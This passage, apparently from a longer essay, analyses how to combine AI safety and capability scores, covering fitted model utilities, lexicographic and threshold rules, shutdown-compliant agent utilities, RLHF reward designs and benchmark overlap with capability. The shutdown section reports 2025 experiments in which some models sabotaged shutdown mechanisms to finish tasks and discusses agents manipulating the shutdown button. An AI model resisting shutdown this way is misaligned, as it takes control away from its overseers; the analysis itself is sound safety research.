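where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles a Bradley–Terry fit, except that the curve is normal instead of logistic and some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others.

The largest models had quite coherent preferences. Fewer than 1% of the triples tested formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Fitted utilities also predicted choices that weren't used in the fitting, more accurately for more capable models.

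The most interesting evidence is that as models grew larger, the utilities Mazeika and colleagues fitted to lotteries came closer to the average utility of each lottery's outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to justify cardinal utilities, so this supports treating the gaps between utilities as meaningful, which a good fit to choices between guaranteed outcomes would not. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a linear formula could predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, and for large models it did almost as well as the direct fit. That makes it less likely that the utilities are only a product of the fitting procedure, though it doesn't show that the model uses them to choose.

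Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by modelling the utility of N units of a good as a ln N + b, with a and b fitted separately for each good. Unless two goods have the same a, their exchange rate depends on the quantity, so the ten-to-one rate needn't hold for other numbers of lives.

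A model's fitted utility is connected to its free choices but leaves many of them unexplained. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, goes further than this evidence when it says that models optimise for values they have learned internally.

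Later studies have confirmed that the preferences are coherent but questioned what that coherence means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and reported what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

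The wording of a question can also change the answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between items such as numbers, names and cities. It found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress a preference by more than chance would explain. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which the individual's interest conflicts with the group's. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Neither study tested the 500 outcomes, so they don't refute the original results, but they give good reason to doubt that one prompt reveals a model's values in general.

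Held-out accuracy can't settle this doubt if all the choices were made under the same wording. A model could rank outcomes one way with one prompt and the opposite way with another, and each ranking could predict 94% of the choices made with its own prompt. Before using fitted utilities to forecast how a model will behave, researchers should check that the utilities predict its choices under new wordings, and then its actions during tasks.

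## Should safety be traded for capability at all?

Like weighted means, scores fitted to choices contain a trade-off rate, so a large enough gain in capability can make up for a loss of safety. Someone who objects to that exchange can use a non-compensatory rule. Four such rules give different answers for these illustrative models. The first two models are the company's original candidates.

| Model | Safety | Capability |
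|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 70 |
| **B** | 80 | 85 |
| **C** | 92 | 40 |
| **D** | 78 | 84 |

The company could exclude every model below a minimum safety level and rank the rest by capability. With a minimum of 85, it would buy A. A lexicographic rule compares safety first and uses capability only to break ties, so the company would buy C. A, B and C are undominated, because only D is worse than another model on both criteria. A buyer with incomplete preferences can rank only some pairs of models. If she is sure only that a safety point is worth between one and two capability points, she ranks A and B above C but can't rank A against B.

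| Rule | Condition it gives up | Can one number represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum safety level** | Continuity | Yes, with a jump at the minimum |
| **Lexicographic rule** | Continuity | Not if both criteria are continuous |
| **Undominated options** | Completeness | No, but the two scores together can |
| **Incomplete preference** | Completeness | No, but a range of trade-off rates can |

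### A minimum safety level

If capability runs from 0 to 100, the company can add 101 to the capability score of every model that scores at least 85 for safety. Every acceptable model then outranks every unacceptable one, and models within each group are ranked by capability. This score is a utility function, and even an additive one, because it is the sum of capability and a safety term of either 0 or 101.

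The rule violates continuity, one of the conditions in Debreu's theorem. A model with 85 for safety and 10 for capability ranks above one with 80 and 95, but if the first model's safety falls to 84.9, it ranks below the second. The rule also gives no weight to extra safety above the minimum, so the company wouldn't give up a single point of capability to raise safety from 85 to 95. If it values that improvement, it can rank the acceptable models by a weighted mean of safety and capability instead.

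A safety minimum causes more trouble when it applies to a probability. Suppose a developer accepts only plans with at most a 1% chance of a serious breach and, among those, picks the one with the highest expected capability. Plan P has a capability of 100 and a 2% chance of a breach, while plan Q has a capability of 50 and no chance of one, so she picks Q. Now suppose she must choose before a coin toss. On heads, the company carries out Q whatever she chose, and on tails it follows her choice. Choosing P now carries a total risk of only 1% and an expected capability of 75, so she chooses P. But if the coin lands tails, she faces the original 2% risk and wants to switch to Q. Her preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, because adding the same 50% chance of Q to both options changed her choice.

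Separate limits also don't cap the total risk. If a developer makes 100 releases, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63%.

### Why a strict priority has no utility function

A utility function can represent a lexicographic rule on any finite list of models, but not if safety and capability can both take any value on a continuous scale. Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

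1. Take any safety level s. Of two models at that level, one with a capability of 2 beats one with a capability of 1, so u(s, 2) is higher than u(s, 1). The numbers between these two values form an interval.
2. If t is a higher safety level than s, even the less capable model at t beats the more capable model at s. The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, and no two intervals overlap.
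3. Every interval contains a fraction. Pick one from each, so that every safety level has a fraction of its own.
4. One can arrange all the fractions in a list that eventually reaches each of them. The safety levels would then fit in a list too. But no list can contain every number on a continuous scale, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century, so u can't exist.

The proof doesn't assume that u is continuous or a sum, so a cleverer formula wouldn't help.

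Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a utility function exists exactly when every criterion except the least important has countably many levels (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). If safety ranks above capability, each safety level needs its own interval on the utility scale to hold all the levels of capability, and the scale has room for only countably many separate intervals.

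Real safety tests meet this condition. A test with 1,000 prompts has only 1,001 possible results, and adding capability divided by 101 to the number of safe answers gives a utility function for the rule. Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* gives a similar formula for a second criterion with no upper limit, using the arctangent to compress it into a range of width one. Anyone can therefore publish a lexicographic leaderboard as a single score despite the theorem, but the score depends on how finely the test measures safety. With 1,000 prompts, the whole range of capability counts for slightly less than 0.1 percentage points of safety, and with 10,000 prompts for slightly less than 0.01.

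### The cost of a trivial gain

The main objection to giving safety strict priority is that even the smallest gain in safety then outweighs any loss of capability. A model that scores 90.1 on safety and 10 on capability ranks above one that scores 90 and 95, although hardly anyone would choose the first.

Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose two models both give safe answers to 90% of all possible prompts, and a lab tests each on 1,000 prompts. If their errors are independent, the measured scores differ by about one percentage point on average and tie only about 3% of the time. In the other 97% of cases, luck on the safety test decides the ranking and capability has no effect.

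People do use such rules, however. Shi and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which about two thirds of the subjects judged smartphones lexicographically. The rule makes more sense for phones because the leading criterion, such as brand, may have only a few levels, so ties are common.

Defenders of priority can therefore group safety scores into coarse bands. With bands five points wide, A and C both fall between 90 and 95, so A beats C on capability, and both still beat B. This rule has a simple utility function, capability plus 101 times the band number. But a trivial gain in safety still decides the outcome at the edge of a band, where a model that scores 90 for safety beats one that scores 89.9, no matter how capable the second model is.

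Fixed bands are better than treating any two safety scores less than two points apart as a tie, even though the tie rule would remove the bands' arbitrary edges. Consider models with safety and capability scores of (90, 60), (88.5, 70) and (87, 80). The second beats the first on capability, because their safety scores are only 1.5 points apart, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because it is three points safer. These preferences form a cycle, which makes the buyer vulnerable to a money pump.

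A threshold answers the objection by giving safety priority only until a model is safe enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a related distinction by the philosopher James Griffin. One value "trumps" another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. A weaker relation, "discontinuity", holds if enough of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. Discontinuity is much easier to defend for safety. A company can believe that no gain in capability would justify a model that readily helps people make nerve gas, without believing the same about one more inappropriate joke in a million conversations.

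### Models that are neither better, worse nor equal

Discarding only dominated models requires neither giving one criterion priority nor setting a trade-off rate, but it often leaves a long shortlist. If ten models' scores are unrelated across criteria, an average of 2.9 models remain with two criteria and 8.1 with five. The shortlist is even longer when the criteria conflict, as safety and capability may.

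A buyer can shorten the list by stating the trade-offs she is sure of. If she is sure only that a safety point is worth between one and two capability points, she prefers one model to another when it has the higher weighted score at every rate in that range. This preference is transitive but incomplete. Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that such preferences can still have a utility function in a weaker sense, in which the preferred option always gets the higher number but a higher number doesn't always indicate a preference. A rate of 1.2 gives the buyer such a function. It ranks B above A, by 181 to 178, although she has no preference between them, so anyone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that she prefers B.

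The small-improvement argument gives a reason to deny that she is indifferent between A and B. Let A+ be a version of A with 91 for safety instead of 90. A+ is clearly better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also have to be better than B. But A+ beats B only at rates above 1.36, so she still can't rank A+ and B. A and B are therefore not equally good for her, even though neither is better.

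The philosopher Joseph Raz used this argument in 1986 to compare careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but a slightly better legal career wouldn't clearly be better than the musical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions of the argument about preferences are older. R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, so two founders of the theory of additive scores knew of the problem by then.

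Critics explain the same cases by ignorance or vagueness. The safety officer may be unable to rank A and B because she doesn't know how much damage A's lapses do, in which case better tests would settle the question. This is probably true of many comparisons of AI models, because the link between a benchmark score and actual harm is poorly understood. Alternatively, there may be no fact about exactly which trade-offs count as improvements, just as nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. John Broome argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counterexamples to his central principle weaken his case.

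Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", for options that are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the last and the final one is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the final sculptor, and a small change in one respect shouldn't make two people incomparable, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too. One could make the same argument with a series of ever less capable versions of B, ending with a version clearly worse than A. Opponents can reply that many small changes may add up to a difference in kind, as they do with baldness.

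Ignorance is the explanation that matters most to someone designing a composite score, because it is the only cause that more testing could remove. If the cause is vagueness, parity or incomparability, the buyer's values don't determine a single trade-off rate, and a published range of rates would describe those values better.

A missing common unit doesn't show that two models are incomparable. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang calls values incommensurable if no unit measures both, and options incomparable if no relation such as "better" holds between them. Justice and mercy may have no common unit, but a policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's decision to let someone off a parking ticket. People can also agree that a large improvement in safety is worth a tiny loss of speed without knowing how to convert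 one into the other. They need a unit, or at least a trade-off rate, only for closer cases.

### Somebody has to choose

One objection to incomplete preferences is that the company must buy something, and if a preference is only a disposition to choose, that choice completes the ranking. Philosophers also worry that if A and B are incomparable, neither choice would be justified. Chang explains that, on a common view, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative.

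A weaker standard requires only that no available option be better than the chosen one. The company may then pick either A or B without committing to a trade-off rate. It could let the help desk staff decide, or pick whichever model is cheaper. This standard still rules out C and D, so an incomplete preference can narrow the options even if it doesn't single one out.

Repeated choices can leave a company with a worse model than it started with. If it ranks B neither above nor below A+ or A, it may swap A+ for B and then B for A. It can avoid this by refusing any model worse than one it has already given up. But its choice between A and B then depends on what it used to own, which a purchasing department may find hard to explain.

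If the company always chose as though a safety point were worth 1.2 capability points, an observer couldn't tell from its purchases that its preferences were incomplete. But if someone proposed a rate of 1.8 instead, a company that really valued a safety point at 1.2 capability points would have a reason to object, while one with incomplete preferences would not.

Benavoli and colleagues give a practical reason for recording the pairs that people can't rank. They model an AI assistant that learns a person's preferences from her choices and can then act immediately, do nothing, or let her decide. If she has to choose between options she can't rank, the assistant treats her inconsistent answers as mistakes. If it also has no uncertainty about what she wants, letting her decide is never its best option, because she might pick the wrong one. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an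 assistant that learned only a single best estimate of her utilities never let her decide.

If she can instead report that two options are incomparable, and otherwise makes no mistakes, letting her decide is never dominated. But when the options are incomparable, acting without her isn't dominated either, so the assistant's preferences allow it to ask her but don't require it. Benavoli and colleagues add the sensible assumption that an undecided assistant takes no action.

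### An agent that accepts being switched off

Benavoli and colleagues also apply lexicographic preferences to the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful AI agent that lets people switch it off. In their model, an outcome consists of whether the agent shuts down and what it does about its task. They set three requirements. The agent must never prefer to stay on when instructed to shut down, and it must never prefer to shut down without that instruction. Its preferences about tasks and about shutdown must also be independent of each other, which makes its utility the sum of a shutdown value and a task value.

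Let g be the value of shutting down minus the value of staying on, and let d be the largest possible difference in value between two ways of doing the task. For the agent to obey a shutdown instruction whatever the task, g must be greater than d. For it to keep working without such an instruction, g must be less than −d. No fixed g meets both requirements. If d is 10, for example, g would have to be both above 10 and below −10.

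The solution is to let the shutdown value depend on the instruction. The agent gets a bonus larger than d for following the instruction.

| | Agent stays on | Agent shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| **No shutdown instruction** | Task value + bonus | Task value |
| **Shutdown instruction** | Task value | Task value + bonus |

The impossibility depends on the agent ranking outcomes the same way whatever the instruction is. It doesn't require additivity, because any fixed ranking would have to place shutting down both above and below staying on, which is impossible. Independence matters more for the solution, because it keeps the bonus the same for every task, so an important task doesn't give the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

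Training could build this assumption into an agent by accident. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if the preference data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent will learn to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often. They recommend building the bonus into the agent and learning only the task values from data.

A finite bonus also fails if the number of tasks has no limit, because an agent could gain up to k times d by disobeying across k tasks, which eventually exceeds any fixed bonus. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient outcome would then have the same infinite value, and the agent couldn't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility with two layers. The agent first compares whether outcomes comply with the instruction, and compares their total task value only if they tie.

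When outcomes are certain, a single number can rank them by compliance first and task value second. This follows from the theorem of Shi and colleagues, because compliance has only two levels. One could give 1 point for compliance and add the total task value after compressing it into a range of width one. The conclusion that a safe agent needs preferences no ordinary utility can express is therefore too strong in this case. But compression changes how the agent compares risky plans, because each extra task adds less than the last when the total is already high. Separate layers for compliance and task value are needed only if task values must add up without limit and the agent must average them over uncertain outcomes.

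Uncertainty is also a problem for strict priorities. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and its consequences are predictable. But an agent that ranked plans by their probability of compliance would still give up any amount of useful work to make itself slightly less likely to miss a shutdown signal. Avoiding this would require a threshold for "reliable enough", which would bring back the problems with thresholds.

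Their model also treats the instruction as fixed. An agent that could influence whether people press the button would get the bonus for obeying in either case, and might prefer the case in which it can keep working. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and therefore the possibility that an agent gives something up now to control the button later. The two-layer utility therefore meets their three requirements but doesn't solve the whole shutdown problem, and they leave its implementation to future work.

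In experiments from 2025, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages. These models evidently didn't treat allowing shutdown as a strict priority.

### Limits and priorities in training

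Safe RLHF, a well-known method from 2023, was designed to avoid a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises the average helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harm score. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the harm score by a weight and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. The weight rises while the average harm score is above the limit and falls while it is below. Each training step therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight. Because the limit applies to an average, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. With a limit of zero, one response with a harm score of 9 is acceptable if nine others have a score of −1.

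Meta's Llama 2 took its reward from the safety score if the prompt had a safety tag or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and from the helpfulness score otherwise. This resembles a minimum safety level, but it can lower the reward when a response becomes safer. On an untagged prompt, a response that scores 0.14 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness gets a reward based on 0.14. If its safety score rises to 0.90, the reward is based on 0.05 instead.

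More recent work varies the weights. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed balance makes models refuse harmless requests and comply with dangerous ones, because the best balance depends on the context. They also criticise Safe RLHF-V, a version of the constrained method for models that process images, for needing a lot of computation, being sensitive to its settings and neglecting context. In their method, GPT-4o scores each response for helpfulness and harmlessness and picks one of five pairs of weights. For example, a question with no safety concerns can get full weight on helpfulness, while a neutral one gets equal weights.

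The method uses a compensatory score for each prompt, except where one weight is zero, but the trade-off rate varies between prompts. This fits the earlier finding that a lapse can matter more in some settings than in others. The choice of weights is harder to justify. GPT-4o rates each response five times, and the final weights shift towards the criterion with less variable ratings. But a criterion can be easy to rate consistently without being important. If GPT-4o's ratings were consistent for helpfulness but varied for safety because a danger was subtle, the method would reduce the weight on safety where caution was most needed.

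Wen and colleagues also found that a reward model learns to combine the two scores better if it also learns each one separately. When the labelled scores of two responses clearly differed, a model that learned helpfulness, harmlessness and their weighted total picked the better response 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model that learned only the total. The labels came from GPT-4o, so this shows that separate scores make its judgements easier to reproduce, but doesn't show that those judgements were right. Models trained with the full method did 5% to 20% better than the alternatives on most of the safety benchmarks for models that process images.

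### Thresholds for release

Developers also use thresholds to decide whether and how to release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, sets High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the High level if its safeguards are sufficient.

A model that crosses such a threshold can still be released, but it has to meet a higher safety standard. This makes sense if harm grows with capability. Suppose a developer caps expected harm by requiring that the share of tasks a model completes, multiplied by its share of unsafe behaviour, be at most 0.02. A model that completes 10% of tasks then needs to behave safely only 80% of the time, one that completes half needs 96%, and one that completes them all needs 98%. A fixed minimum safety rate would be too strict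 for the weakest model or too lax for the strongest.

Outsiders can't easily tell which rule a developer follows. If a developer shelves a model because it sometimes exceeded its authority in internal tests, the decision could have come from a minimum safety level, a lexicographic rule, or a weighted sum with a high weight on safety. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know whether the developer would still have shelved the model if it had been much more capable.

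A threshold has the advantage that a developer can commit to it in advance and outsiders can check whether she kept to it. With a weighted score, she can always argue that the latest gain in capability was large enough to offset a loss in safety. But measurement error can let a model pass when it is below the threshold. If the minimum is 90% safe answers on a test of 1,000 prompts and a model's true rate is 89.5%, the model has about a 32% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh prompts and reports the best result, the chance rises to about 86%. A credible threshold therefore needs a rule about retesting, and should require the model to pass by more than the margin of error.

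## Does the safety score measure something separate from capability?

A minimum safety level or a weight on safety protects people only if the safety score measures safety. Many safety tests also reward general ability, because a model must understand a question about fraud or prejudice to answer it well. A company that averages the score from such a test with a capability score counts capability twice.

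Suppose the company standardises both scores by turning them into z-scores, and finds a correlation of 0.7 between them. The safety score is then

s = 0.7c + e,

where c is the capability score and e is the part of the safety score that capability doesn't predict. With equal weights, the composite is

0.5s + 0.5c = 0.85c + 0.5e.

The standard deviation of e is also smaller than that of c, at about 0.71. Capability therefore accounts for 85% of the variance in a score that is nominally half safety. A model that is one standard deviation above average in capability, and as safe as its capability predicts, scores 0.85. A model of average capability scores only 0.71, even if its e is two standard deviations above average.

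A larger safety weight doesn't solve the problem. Even if the company used only the safety score s, one standard deviation of capability would still move the result by 0.70, about as much as one standard deviation of e. If safety and capability are negatively correlated, the composite can hardly reward capability at all. With s = −0.7c + e, for example, equal weights put only 0.15 on capability.

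### How much safety benchmarks overlap with capability

The first systematic evidence came from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the first principal component of the models' results on twelve capability benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of the standardised results that varies most between models. This score captured 70.8% of the variance in the results. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher meant safer.

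| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MT-Bench** | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| **CrowS-Pairs** | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| **Human Jailbreaks** | Resisting jailbreak prompts | −0.31 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |
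| **WMDP (biology)** | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA ranked these models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. They warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names.

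Averaging several safety tests can hide their overlap with capability. Capability largely determines scores on both ETHICS and the biology part of WMDP, but the two correlations have opposite signs and similar strength, so an index averaging the two tests would be almost uncorrelated with capability.

Small changes to a test can also change what it measures. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the correlation between safety scores and capability was −0.37 for ambiguous questions and 0.77 for questions whose text settles the answer. The designers included the second kind for contrast, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results on it as a safety measure.

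Sometimes the formula causes the overlap. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If we consider only whether the model's chosen answer is right, the Brier score is the average of

(p − q)² + p(1 − p),

where q is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. In an illustrative case, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. An overconfident model that is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time gets 0.098. It wins because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure based on the first term alone had one of 0.20.

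These correlations depend on the models tested, which were all from 2024 or earlier and ranged from a tiny Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B. A buyer usually compares models of similar capability. If the models on her shortlist differ in capability by a fifth of a standard deviation, then at a correlation of 0.82 this accounts for a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations in their safety scores, while e has a standard deviation of 0.57. Double counting is therefore a bigger problem for a leaderboard that covers the whole field than for this buyer.

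The correlations can also change over time. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the same team's post explaining its findings, TruthfulQA scores were less correlated with capability among weaker models, and sycophancy may follow the same pattern. A reader's comment on the post suggests using the slope, meaning how much the safety score rises with capability, instead of the correlation. This is right for a composite of raw scores. If safety rises by only 0.1 points for each capability point, equal weights become 0.55 on capability (c) and 0.5 on the rest of the safety score (e), however high the correlation is.

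### Three agent benchmarks, three rankings

A company choosing a model to act as an agent may want to use a single agent-safety benchmark as its safety score. An audit by Wang, Han and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" earns a higher F1 score on R-Judge than five real models do. They also tested whether agent-safety benchmarks can replace one another, running four of them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the four produced results for the same 18 models.

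In R-Judge, a model judges records of what other agents did. R-Judge specificity is the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table shows four of the 18 models, and higher scores mean safer models.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
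|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| **o3-mini** | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| **GPT-4.1 nano** | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| **Mixtral 8x22B** | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the least safe on R-Judge specificity and the second least safe on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect low capability, because a model that tries to do a harmful task and fails counts as safe. More generally, Reynolds argues that a single pass/fail label can't show whether a model refused, lacked the ability, hit a tool error or faced conflicting instructions.

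The three benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A designer can put Llama 3.1 8B at the top or the bottom by choosing which one to call "safety", before setting any weights.

Wang, Han and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety among 18 models. Their earlier figure for seven models was −0.64, which they took as a sign that models that resist harmful tasks also raise more false alarms. Strong correlations often arise by chance in samples this small. A quarter of all sets of seven models drawn from the 18 have a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The figure for 18 models is also unstable, because leaving out one developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

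The safety score's correlation with capability depends on how one scores the answers. On R-Judge, across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was +0.71 for balanced accuracy but only +0.16 for specificity. Both measures use the same answers, but balanced accuracy also counts how many unsafe records a model catches, and more capable models tended to catch more. If these were ordinary correlations between standardised scores, a 50/50 composite would give capability an effective weight of about 0.86 with balanced accuracy and 0.58 with specificity.

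Specificity's low correlation with capability isn't a reason to prefer it. Random scores would be uncorrelated with capability too, and a model that labeled every record safe would get perfect specificity. The correlation fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20, so it may change again.

The audit has other limits. It ran each model once on each test, and it ran only five models on the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo. MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, measure knowledge and reasoning but not skill with tools, so the audit may have missed some overlap between the safety scores and agents' abilities. Wang, Han and colleagues also changed their plans as results came in, and they treat all their analyses as exploratory.

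### What expected harm would require

A safety score could be unrelated to capability and still be a poor measure of harm. Expected harm depends on how often people make each kind of harmful request, how often the model complies, and how much damage results:

expected harm = N × (p₁f₁L₁ + p₂f₂L₂ + …).

Here N is the number of requests, p is the share of requests of a given kind, f is the model's failure rate on that kind, and L is the average harm per failure. A benchmark's overall pass rate reflects only the failure rates, weighted by how many test prompts of each kind the designers happened to write.

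*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and stopped when new ones showed no new patterns, but moderate coding errors wouldn't change the finding that most benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates.

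Some of the others have a language model judge severity. This is risky because the model may not follow the definition it is given. Reynolds cites an experiment in which model judges given modified safety definitions changed 5% of their verdicts on average, when following the definitions would have changed more than 15%.

Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for prevalence. For each kind of harmful request, they multiply the share that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real requests that are of that kind. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with chatbots.

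| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-harm** | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| **Hate and toxicity** | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| **Violence and extremism** | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| **Sexual content** | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

Two of the published results don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, not 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, not 0.0012. The paper's appendix reverses the two refusal rates, which would give 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main table seems to have swapped both the rates and the results. With either set of rates, the model complies with requests for sexual content far more often than with requests about violence, the reverse of what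 the published results suggest.

The mistake doesn't invalidate the idea behind the adjustment. Refusal rates between 81% and 98% look fairly similar, but the adjusted frequencies differ by a factor of several hundred.

Yu and colleagues say that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within one kind of request, because the adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but not for the total across kinds. In the appendix's figures, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests on average over the four kinds, and Llama 3 8B refuses 83%. But the adjusted frequencies add up to about 20,000 failures per million requests for Opus and 13,700 for Llama, because Opus refuses a smaller share of requests for sexual content, the most common kind.

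Whether Llama is therefore safer depends on how severe the failures are. For Claude 3 Haiku, each self-harm failure would have to do 800 to 1,000 times as much damage as each sexual-content failure for the two categories to do equal harm in total. Someone might well think it does. Adjusting for prevalence but not severity puts nearly all the weight on the most common failures, which may be the least harmful.

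Severity is also hard to average. Yu and colleagues estimate a platform's annual liability for copyright infringement by multiplying a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of jailbreak requests, a 0.2% chance of litigation, 3.65 million requests and an award of $31,591. They get about $14,000 and round it to $10,000. But they averaged the award on a logarithmic scale, and expected liability requires the arithmetic mean. If awards are lognormally distributed with the spread they report, the arithmetic mean is about 13 times as high, mostly because of a few huge awards, and the liability is nearly $180,000.

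Exposure is a separate issue because it depends on a product's popularity as well as on the model. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Total potential harm should matter to a regulator deciding which product to examine first, while a school choosing a model for its pupils should compare both models at the same number of conversations.

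The prevalence figures are rough because WildChat's users may differ from a company's customers, and attackers look for the requests on which a model fails. They are still better than using the number of test prompts as an estimate of prevalence, which people usually do unintentionally.

### When capability makes a model safer

Defenders of the correlated benchmarks can reasonably reply that a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and give less false medical advice. If its safety score is higher for that reason, the score is correct, and a company has no reason to care whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger training run. Preferential independence doesn't require uncorrelated scores either, because it concerns what a buyer wants, not which models exist.

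Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and in their post they describe the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Their main concern is how to direct research. They think safety researchers should work on something else if a problem will shrink anyway as models improve.

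A research funder and a buyer therefore need different numbers. Take two models from the opening example, where s = 0.7c + e. Model X has c = 1 and e = 0, so its safety score is 0.7. Model Y has c = −1 and e = 0.5, so its safety score is −0.2. If s measures how rarely a model causes harm, X is the safer purchase, and a buyer who removed the effect of capability and ranked models by e would wrongly choose Y. But a funder deciding whose safety methods to support would look for models like Y, which is safer than expected for its capability.

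The reply works only if the part of the safety score that correlates with capability reflects less harm. This is plausible for TruthfulQA, since users of a more accurate model believe fewer falsehoods. It is doubtful for ETHICS, because a model can recognise that something is wrong and do it anyway. In the 2024 data, more capable models tended to have better moral knowledge, but they were also more sycophantic.

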